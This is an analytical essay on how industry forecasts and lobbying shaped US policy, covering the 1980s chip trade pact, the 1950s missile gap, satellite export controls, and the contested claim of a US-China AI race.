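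By late September 1986, the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled because the Commerce Department had based the first minimum prices on old production data. Prices fell the next quarter, but the Japanese government was pressing its companies to cut output to comply with the U.S.-Japan semiconductor agreement. Memory prices normally fell steeply, but when demand for computers surged, the chip's price rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988.

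The computer companies Tandem, IBM and Hewlett-Packard formed the Computer Systems Policy Project in early 1989. They charged other companies $50,000 to join and copied the SIA's method of sending chief executives to Washington. In their invitation, they warned that without joint action the government might adopt policies "counterproductive, and in some cases inimical" to their interests. The group then told the Trade Representative that the agreement should not be extended.

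The Trade Representative's office told the two industries to settle the dispute between themselves. In October 1990 they jointly declared the minimum prices a "success" and asked the government to stop setting them. The 20% target stayed, but its deadline moved back a year to the end of 1992, and a new five-year agreement in June 1991 had similar terms. The two industries, despite their opposed interests, got the policy corrected, but it took more than four years from the first price shock. The buyers had known about the harm all along but had no organisation to make their case.

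Rough calculations by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott, which Irwin cites, suggest that the agreement cost American buyers $1.2 billion, that the American chipmakers who had asked for it gained $260 million, and that foreign chipmakers gained $835 million.

### How the forecasts turned out

In March 1992 the SIA warned that the agreement was "at the threshold of failure". By the fourth quarter, foreign companies had 20.2% of the Japanese chip market, helped by a weak Japanese economy and pressure from Tokyo on Japanese buyers. Their share had fallen to nearly 18% by mid-1993.

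The industry was right that American companies were losing the memory business. Most of them never returned to it, and U.S. Memories, a consortium to revive American production, collapsed in January 1990. But Japan lost its dominance too. The higher prices helped South Korean companies enter the market, and by the mid-1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM producer.

The Defense Science Board's task force was wrong in its biggest forecast, that the manufacture of microprocessors and other advanced chips was "very likely to follow DRAMs" abroad. American companies instead moved into microprocessors, where sales grew by over 20% a year between 1988 and 1992, compared with about 7% for memory. American chipmakers' share of the world market stopped falling in the mid-1980s, although their share of the home market fell from about 83% in 1986 to 70% in 1992.

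A warning can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Irwin (1996) argued in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* that the trade agreement had little to do with the recovery, because companies did well by leaving memory chips, the product that the agreement mainly protected. This seems right to me about the agreement, but Sematech's effect is harder to judge.

 

Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996) compared two explanations of what Sematech did. If the consortium committed members to research whose benefits leak to rivals, their research spending should have risen, and a subsidy would make sense. If it let members share work that each would otherwise have done alone, spending should have fallen, and the companies would have had good reason to pay for it themselves. Irwin and Klenow found that spending fell and concluded that Sematech mainly reduced duplication.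 *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. Research spending is also a poor measure of research quality. Sematech may have contributed to the recovery, but nobody has shown that it did.

Micron's next case is a better test of how accurate the industry's numbers were. In 1992 Micron accused South Korean companies of dumping, and the Commerce Department, working from Micron's information, announced a preliminary dumping margin of 87.4% for Samsung. After the Korean companies supplied their own cost data, the department set Samsung's final margin at 0.74%.

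### The case for the security concern

The military worry also existed outside the industry. The CIA was concerned about dependence on foreign chips in the mid-1980s. In January 1986 a senior Pentagon official commissioned a survey of the growing number of studies of foreign dependence from the Mobilization Concepts Development Center. Some of the examples were serious. The Pentagon confirmed to Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *The Uncertain Lifeline*, that one German plant near the Czechoslovak border made all the high-purity silicon the United States bought for the chips in thousands of missile guidance systems. One air-to-air missile had 16 foreign components, and losing them would have stopped production for up to 18 months.

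Defenders also have a good answer to the 3% figure, which is that weapons in production in 1987 used designs from the 1970s and early 1980s, when American companies still led, so a survey of them would miss a dependence that was only beginning. Even McCarten, a critic of the task force, accepted in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports* that the danger was real and objected mainly to putting the Pentagon in charge of the rescue.

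The remedies are harder to defend than the concern. The task force itself wrote that foreign parts were not a critical problem if the United States could replace them in time, and it advised Pentagon programme offices to record where parts came from and either stockpile them or find domestic suppliers. That would have dealt with the silicon and the missile parts without raising the price of computer memory. It would not have addressed the larger fear that the newest chip technology would move abroad altogether, but the evidence for that fear was mostly the forecast about microprocessors.

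## The missile gap and the satellite export dispute

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. These missiles could carry nuclear warheads from one country to the other. An executive of the company that built the first American ICBM encouraged this belief in a "missile gap". Satellite photographs of the places where the missiles should have been eventually showed that it was false. That makes this forecast easier to judge than the Defense Science Board's later forecast about microprocessors, which took years to fail.

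### The Gaither report

In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a committee of private citizens for advice on surviving a nuclear attack. Rowan Gaither, the chairman of the Ford Foundation's board, led it until he fell ill. The members reported on 7 November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to the National Guardian (1958), several of them wanted the president to publish the report "to alert the people", but he stamped it top secret.

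The report stayed secret for about two weeks. The New York Herald Tribune published details on 23 November, and by 27 November a news agency's account had reached New Zealand, where it is preserved in the newspaper archive Papers Past. On 20 December Chalmers Roberts of The Washington Post published the fullest version. Senator Clark then told the Senate that many of its members knew Roberts's article was accurate, so the report had evidently circulated in the Capitol too.

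Halperin (1961), in *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process*, concluded that the leaks apparently came from both the administration and the committee. Gaither himself kept out of it. Some supporters of the committee's proposals would have backed almost any increase in government spending. But Robert Sprague, the industrialist who helped lead the committee after Gaither's illness, supported the proposals even though he generally disliked spending, which is decent evidence that he was sincere but not that he was right.

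White House officials wanted to know how much of the Gaither report senators had already heard. Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, replied that in November he had given a Senate subcommittee all but a few of its points about Soviet strength, in more detail. The Gaither committee had added a comparison of American and Soviet forces and a timetable. The leak therefore revealed little about the Soviet Union that senators had not heard, but it gave the public a date by which the country would be in danger.

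The committee did not get its most expensive proposal, fallout shelters costing $22.5 billion. Budget officials calculated in January 1958 that the government could fund the committee's most urgent measures and still run a surplus over five years, but that adding the shelters would produce a $19 billion deficit, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. The secretaries of state and defence both opposed a programme on that scale, and Eisenhower never adopted it. The government kept the report secret until January 1973, when a review board overruled the National Security Council and released it (Gwertzman, 1973, *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S*).

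### Colonel Lanphier's figures

The official intelligence forecast of November 1957 was alarming even without claims from industry. Analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection of declassified documents and histories, reprints an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles to an earlier scare about bombers. The CIA published the collection and looks good in the account, but Kaplan is from outside the agency. Air Force analysts had predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because they had calculated that the Soviets would need about that many to destroy their American targets. CIA economists then looked at the tail numbers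 in photographs of the planes. The numbers ran from 10 to 14, then 20 to 24, then 30 to 34, so the factory was building bombers in batches of five rather than the ten that the Air Force had assumed. The Soviets launched Sputnik as the bomber forecast collapsed, and the Air Force analysts applied the same number to missiles.

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Some Air Force intelligence officers worried that such a low count would lower the forecast of Soviet missiles and weaken the case for a large American missile force. A rumor that the CIA was suppressing evidence of other tests reached Thomas Lanphier, a wartime fighter pilot who was now assistant to the president of Convair, which made the Atlas missile. Lanphier passed it on to Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary he had once worked for, who was now a Democratic senator and wanted to be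 president.

On 6 August the two men went to see Allen Dulles, the CIA director. When Dulles asked where their information came from, they told him it came from his own and other parts of the intelligence system. Three weeks later Symington set out the competing figures in his *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*. The CIA's figure was six long-range tests, while one of the pair's sources put the number at about 80 and the other at about 55.

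Symington also had good reason to doubt that the Soviets could get from six tests to 500 working missiles in two or three years, since the United States planned about 100 test flights of the Atlas before it had 64 ready to fire. One of the CIA's two numbers had to be wrong, and Symington and Lanphier assumed it was the number of tests. Dulles had an interagency committee under an Air Force colonel look for uncounted tests, and it found none. Its best guess was that Lanphier's informants had included launches of shorter-range missiles, because an American radar in Turkey covered the test ranges for both. Over the following months, the CIA slowly accepted that the forecast of 500 was too high.

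Lanphier had spotted a real inconsistency and explained it in a way that would sell more missiles. He may well have believed his explanation, since in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests.

Eisenhower was not persuaded. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that he told Symington that Lanphier could not have seen the full evaluation, because officers at lower levels handle scraps of reporting, many of them unreliable. He also reminded Symington of the mistake about the bombers. He could not mention the U-2, the secret spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. Privately, he suspected that missile makers were stirring up public demand for missiles, and Time magazine later described Lanphier as an "overzealous missilemaker" who seemed to confirm his suspicion.

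### Four launchers

The forecasts that intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 were already lower than those of 1957. Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, later compared them with the number of launchers that the Soviets really had. Bird and Bird reprint their figures:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast by the intelligence agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
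| Forecast by the Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

Because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the analysts had assumed they would deploy it widely. But its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment, so the Soviets built only a handful of sites and waited for a better design.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, covered this up by boasting of mass production. He told his son that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. He could also find out whether they believed in it, because an American officer with access to the intelligence estimates, William Whalen, was spying for the Soviets, as the historian John Prados said at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap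 Controversy*.

Proving that Soviet missiles did not exist was difficult. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites, which it initially withheld from the interagency committee on missiles. In April 1960 the committee's experts finished reviewing about 95 possible sites and could confirm only one, an already known test range. Air Force officers replied that the others were in places the U-2 had not photographed. One intelligence officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and missiles, gave briefings about Soviet missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

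The Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended the flights. In August the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was passing secrets to the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. By the summer of 1961 satellites had photographed enough territory for analysts to rule out many of the suspected sites. On 21 September they estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, which was still too high.

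Each military service's forecast supported its case for funding. The Air Force, which would get most of the new missiles, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast no more than 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. That was twelve times the actual number, but closer than anyone else's forecast. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took it seriously, partly because the Army and Navy had such an obvious motive. Naval intelligence also had a poor record, since its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. Officials therefore had seemingly prudent reasons for giving the most accurate forecast the least weight.

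### Who believed it

Convair was the only party involved that sold missiles, so Lanphier had a plain commercial interest. But nobody has shown that he made anything up. His figures seem to have come from Air Force officers who had misread radar data. The officers wanted a bigger Air Force and also sincerely thought the Soviets were preparing to attack. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association, a former intelligence official, says it is hard to reach firm conclusions about their motives.

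Symington was ambitious, but he was also poorly informed. Senators did not know about the U-2, and most of the Democrats saw only the Air Force's estimates. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, also saw only those estimates. The CIA stopped sending its own to contractors after 1958, the year the forecasts peaked. RAND's strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50. One of them, Albert Wohlstetter, published an influential article in 1959 on how vulnerable American bombers were. Readers could easily have taken it as independent support for the missile gap, although it relied on the same Air Force numbers.

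John F. Kennedy had less excuse, because he received an intelligence briefing on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960, during his presidential campaign. Day shows this in *Of myths and missiles* with a declassified letter from Dulles. In October Kennedy was still telling television viewers that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. In his defence, the official forecasts that summer were still far too high, and the first satellite photographs came a month after the briefing.

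Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* recounts that Kennedy, seventeen days after taking office, read in The New York Times that his own defence study had found no evidence of a missile gap, and telephoned his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in a fury. Later, on a secret White House tape, McNamara blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy joked that he was one of the people who had spread it.

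Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) gives the best available measure of the cost. Within months of taking office, Kennedy obtained two extra appropriations that raised the defence budget by more than 15%, and Preble argues that the administration sustained the myth to justify them. The myth can't explain the whole increase, because Kennedy also wanted larger conventional forces and faced a crisis over Berlin. Lanphier's contribution is harder to isolate. The agencies did not raise their estimates in response to him, but he supplied information to the senator who led the public campaign, and that campaign helped to elect a president who spent more on defence.

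### Satellites on Chinese rockets

Forty years after Lanphier's visit to the CIA, Congress refused to believe satellite manufacturers in a dispute over exports. Winter-Levy noted that opponents of AI controls now cite the result as a warning.

American law had long classed communications satellites as munitions, so a manufacturer needed a State Department licence to send one abroad, even if only for launch on a foreign rocket. The Commerce Department, which licensed most other advanced technology, gave more weight to lost sales. Hughes and Loral, two leading American satellite makers, had customers who wanted cheap launches on China's Long March rockets, and in the 1990s they pressed President Clinton to move satellite licensing to Commerce. They argued mainly that European companies would supply the satellites if American ones could not. This is an argument from foreign availability, which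 holds that a control is pointless if foreign suppliers offer an equivalent product, and officials can test whether they do.

Hughes and Loral both had access to the Clinton administration. Hughes's chairman, Michael Armstrong, lobbied Clinton directly, and Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. President George H. W. Bush had already moved licensing of some satellite exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1992. Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided in 1995 to keep the rest at State, but Clinton overruled him in March 1996.

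By then two Chinese rockets had failed with the companies' satellites aboard. A Long March exploded in January 1995 carrying a satellite built by Hughes, and Hughes engineers discussed the causes with the Chinese. In February 1996 another, carrying a Loral satellite, veered off course seconds after launch and crashed near a village, killing at least six people by the official count. Insurers would not cover the next launch without an independent review, so Loral organised one that included Hughes specialists. In May the reviewers sent their draft report to the Chinese without a State Department licence. This was a serious breach because much of the engineering that makes a satellite launcher reliable also makes a ballistic missile reliable. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay $20 million to settle the government's civil charges, and in 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business,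 agreed to pay $32 million.

The New York Times brought the affair to public attention in April 1998, and the House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The committee concluded in its report that the two companies had helped China make its rockets more reliable, and that this could benefit its missiles. Scholars at Stanford later criticised the report for factual errors and weakly supported allegations. In October 1998, before the committee had finished its report, Congress put all satellites and their parts back on the munitions list, effective the following March. The committee completed the classified report in January 1999 and published a version of it in May.

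Congress wrote the rule into statute, so no president could relax it, and applied it to sales to NATO allies as well as to China. A European company that used an American component now needed the State Department's permission to export its satellite. Some European manufacturers redesigned their satellites to avoid American parts, and starting in 2005 Chinese rockets launched several of them.

The manufacturers' claim about foreign competition was only partly true when they made it, because European satellites depended on American parts. The new law gave European companies a reason to build satellites without those parts. The American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% a decade later, by the industry's own figures. Licensing was not the only cause, since the collapse of the telecommunications boom cut orders after 2000 and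 European companies were improving anyway.

In 2012 the Pentagon and the State Department advised Congress that most commercial communications satellites could safely leave the munitions list. Congress restored the president's power to move them in a law signed in January 2013, and new rules in 2014 returned most of them to the Commerce Department's control. The ban on exporting them to China or launching them there remained.

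### Two ways of getting it wrong

Hughes and Loral had made two claims that Congress should have judged separately. The first was that officials could trust them with sensitive technology, and the unlicensed report was a good reason not to. The second was that European companies would take their customers. Officials could have checked this without taking Hughes and Loral at their word, by looking at what the Europeans were selling and whose parts they used. Congress instead rejected the second claim out of anger over the first. It could have kept tight control over launches in China, where the harm had occurred, without treating a sale to a British or Canadian broadcaster as an arms deal.

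Dulles handled Lanphier better. Although Lanphier had an obvious interest in the matter, Dulles heard him out, had someone check the one number that could be checked, and rejected it when no supporting evidence turned up. This didn't help in public, because the best evidence was secret and voters had to choose between the president's word and the senator's.

The costs are hard to compare. Taxpayers paid for the missile gap, while the satellite law cost mainly the manufacturers and their workers. The law may also have improved security, but nobody can say how much more Chinese engineers would have learned from further joint launches. The satellite mistake took much longer to correct. Photographs settled the missile question within about four years of the first forecast, but nobody could observe how many satellites American companies would have sold under a different law, and Congress no longer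 believed the manufacturers, who had the best estimates.

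## The argument that America is in an AI race with China

Race framing presents a policy choice as a step in a contest with a rival state that one side will win. Executives, investors and officials have used the claim that America is in an AI race with China to argue for both tighter and looser export controls, for more defence spending, and for the defeat of state safety laws. The claim is harder to check than the missile gap, a dispute over how many weapons the Soviet Union had built, which photographs eventually settled. It is harder because it combines a judgment about what Chinese leaders want with a forecast of what the winner would gain.

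In full, the argument runs:

1. China is trying to reach the most powerful AI first.
2. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage.
3. The proposed policy changes who gets there.
4. So the government should adopt the policy.

"The most powerful AI" usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work at least as well as the best people, or a superintelligence far beyond that. Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth follows only if the advantage outweighs the policy's downsides, a condition that people making the argument rarely mention.

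### Who has used it, and for what

American worries about Chinese AI began in earnest in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Starting that year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to compete. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026 and discussed their article on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

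OpenAI's leaders also considered starting a race themselves by having countries compete to fund the company, according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. Jack Clark, then its policy director, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" in which "all of the nations need to give us funding", since a country that refused would fear the ones that paid. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit, and eventually got billions from Microsoft. Altman's warning seems to have been wrong, and it did not persuade the officials who checked it, though it would have brought his company a lot of money if it had.

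In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that if Congress restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that his prepared notes also said breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The remark about facial recognition was plausible, but it had no bearing on whether Facebook had protected its users.

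The argument had a clearer effect on policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired. In 2021 the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022, and Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind them. Many of the commission's members came from companies that could expect to receive some of that Pentagon money, but the export controls would reduce American equipment makers' sales.

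Congress heard the argument often after the release of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators in July 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's hearings in 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses often invoked hostility between countries, and several senators then repeated the witnesses' claim that unrestricted AI development was linked to American values.

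Two essays from 2024 made the most ambitious versions of the argument. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that allied democracies build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips, then offer a share of the benefits to countries that came to support them. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China. He soon launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, gives him a reason to want others to believe his forecast, but it also suggests that he believes it.

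Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release, also made this argument that year. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The main objection in his veto message was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risks of how people use them, so the China argument may have had little to do with his decision.

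In March 2025 AI companies sent the Trump administration their advice on its AI Action Plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows that OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let companies train models on copyrighted work. It also argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Its warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" has a factual basis in China's 2017 plan, but that plan is not evidence that American copyright law will decide who leads in 2030.

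Google and Anthropic used similar language in their submissions. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic wanted agencies to remove barriers to using AI quickly, and warned that an energy shortage might force American developers abroad. The administration's July 2025 plan aimed to discourage state regulation and speed up data-centre construction. It's hard to credit the companies with these policies, because the president had revoked the Biden administration's AI order on his first day in office, before any of them made a submission.

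Much of this history comes from *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, and from the companion article in Transformer, an online publication about AI that Hashim edits. They trace who made the argument, which policies each speaker used it to support, and how money and jobs linked the speakers to officials. Two networks stand out, one under Biden and one under Trump. The first included Schmidt's circle, the research institutes RAND and CSET, and Anthropic, which expected AGI soon and wanted to keep chips from China. The second consists of investors and officials with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Peter Thiel and the defence contractor Scale AI. They have mostly doubted that AGI is near, and define winning as getting the world to use American technology.

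Both networks said that America had to win the AI race, but they drew opposite conclusions about chip sales. The race argument therefore doesn't support a particular policy until someone defines what winning means. The method can show that the people making an argument stood to gain from it and knew the officials who acted on it, but it can't show that officials would have acted differently without them.

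### What China is trying to do

Chinese leaders want to lead in AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a plan by the state-owned Bank of China to invest 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI as evidence against the claim that the race is a fiction. It also cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

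The evidence that the Chinese state is aiming for AGI is much thinner. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) draws the same contrast between Beijing's long-term development goals and Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have far less money. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in America and $9.3 billion in China, and the American figure rose to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). These figures understate Chinese spending, since the state provides much of the money there, but the state would have to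 spend an enormous amount to fill the gap.

Beijing's deliberations are secret, so official plans might leave out the most important project, but its chips would be harder to hide. A state programme to reach AGI by the methods American companies use would have to gather a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) goes further, writing that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

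Those who think the rivalry is real can fairly reply that it doesn't depend on a Chinese plan to build AGI. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) treats AI as the central contest between the two countries. Analysts at oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, argue that smaller countries can manage with AI that is merely good enough, but that the competition between the United States and China is "genuinely first-past-the-post" because the best models, the most computing power and the best researchers will help decide which of them dominates. A Chinese company could also reach AGI first without its government having planned it. There is therefore good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. People who defend the race argument tend to establish the first claim and then recommend policies that make sense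 only if the second is true.

The second claim could still become true. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, the kind of program Altman had wrongly attributed to China. Analysts at Rhodium Group describe a snowball effect in which American technology controls and China's responses reinforce each other. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

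### How large the lead is, and whether it would last

Estimates of the American lead vary widely:

- The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has been as short as four months and as long as fourteen.
- Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March and declared that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).
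- Bloomberg Intelligence called a gap of 6% in June a record low, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, gave about 3% in October and also called it the lowest on record.
- By late November the lead looked as if it might be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

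Percentages are a poor way to express the lead. Stanford's 2025 index, for example, gave a gap of 1.7% on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, and the best models then scored a little under 1,400. A lead of 1.7% was therefore about 24 points, so voters preferred the American model's answer about 53% of the time. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to about 1% without any change in the models. Voters may also fail to notice improvements that matter in hard research or cyberattacks. A lead in months at least shows how long the rival needs to catch up, which is what matters for the argument.

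Speakers can choose whichever estimate of the gap suits them. A company that wants help against China benefits if the gap looks small, and so does a Chinese state newspaper. Khrushchev and the American missile makers both benefited from the missile gap in much the same way. President Trump, who prefers light regulation, says that America is "leading China, and all others".

The best argument that being first would give a country a lasting advantage is that AI could speed up AI research. If a model can do the work of the engineers who build its successor, a lead of a few months could widen quickly, and the leading country might use the resulting superintelligence to find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and think that companies' heavy use of AI coding agents may be an early sign of it. They also report two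 objections. The political scientist James Fearon argues that an enemy could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would find hard to overcome, and others think that spies could soon steal whatever gave the leading country its edge.

Nobody can test Fearon's point yet because it is about weapons that don't exist, but there is a good deal of evidence on how fast AI itself spreads. Abiri notes that the cost of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and that DeepSeek matched an earlier OpenAI model after a training run that cost about $6 million, though its total development cost was probably much higher. American companies had about ten times as much computing capacity as Chinese ones but still couldn't keep a lead of more than a few months. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since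 January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

People who make the race argument cite how closely China follows as evidence that the danger is urgent, but the closer China follows, the less a lead seems to last. They can answer that leads have been short only because humans still do most of the research, and that the lead will matter when machines take over that work. This position is coherent, but it implies that being ahead today is worth little in itself, and that a policy helps only if it preserves the lead until machines take over, which could happen at a time nobody can predict.

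### Whether the policy changes who wins

The argument needs testing separately for each proposal, because chip controls and a copyright exemption affect the race in very different ways. Speakers who invoke China seldom test it this way. Chip controls raised costs for Chinese developers but also pushed them towards models that need less computing, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

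The clearest recent test of this argument concerns safety rules. On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump postponed the order hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) gives the same explanation.

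Competition with China may not have been the main reason for the delay. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a person familiar with the matter says the signing was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". David Sacks, an investor who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser, called Trump that day to object, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump. Musk publicly denied pressing for a delay, as PYMNTS reported, while OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor. So companies that all describe themselves as racing China disagreed about whether the order would slow them down. In June Trump signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30.

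The May draft probably would not have changed who wins the race. The best argument against it is that ninety days is a large part of a seven-month lead, and companies might have felt unable to refuse. But the order would have affected when a company releases a model, and the company could have kept training the next one in the meantime. A company can also let officials test a model while its own staff are still testing it. The loss would mostly have been some revenue and a delay in learning from customers.

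Abiri, a legal scholar, gives the most systematic criticism of using the race to oppose safety rules. Abiri accepts, for the sake of argument, that countries are competing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would make them safer. Using company submissions, speeches and existing studies rather than new data, Abiri finds that the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that the security gained from being first outweighs the danger of a hasty release. Abiri rejects all three and argues that unregulated racing makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely.

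The evidence against the second assumption is uneven. Drug regulation is a good example. After Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration industry fees and fixed deadlines, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Another is a British scheme that let financial start-ups try products under supervision and cut the time to authorisation by 40%, though the start-ups had to apply, so they may have been better prepared than most. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. Abiri concedes that American banking rules passed in 2010 raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The evidence shows that a well-designed rule needn't slow an industry much, but not that any particular AI rule is well designed.

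Abiri is more convincing in arguing that Chinese companies do face rules. Sacks wrote in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not." But since 2023, China had required companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The search company Baidu had to delay its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it, although later models were cleared within weeks. Beijing had also dropped a broader licensing requirement from its draft rules, partly to help its developers. The Chinese rules mainly concern political content, so Sacks could still make the much narrower claim that China doesn't require companies to report on their models' most dangerous abilities.

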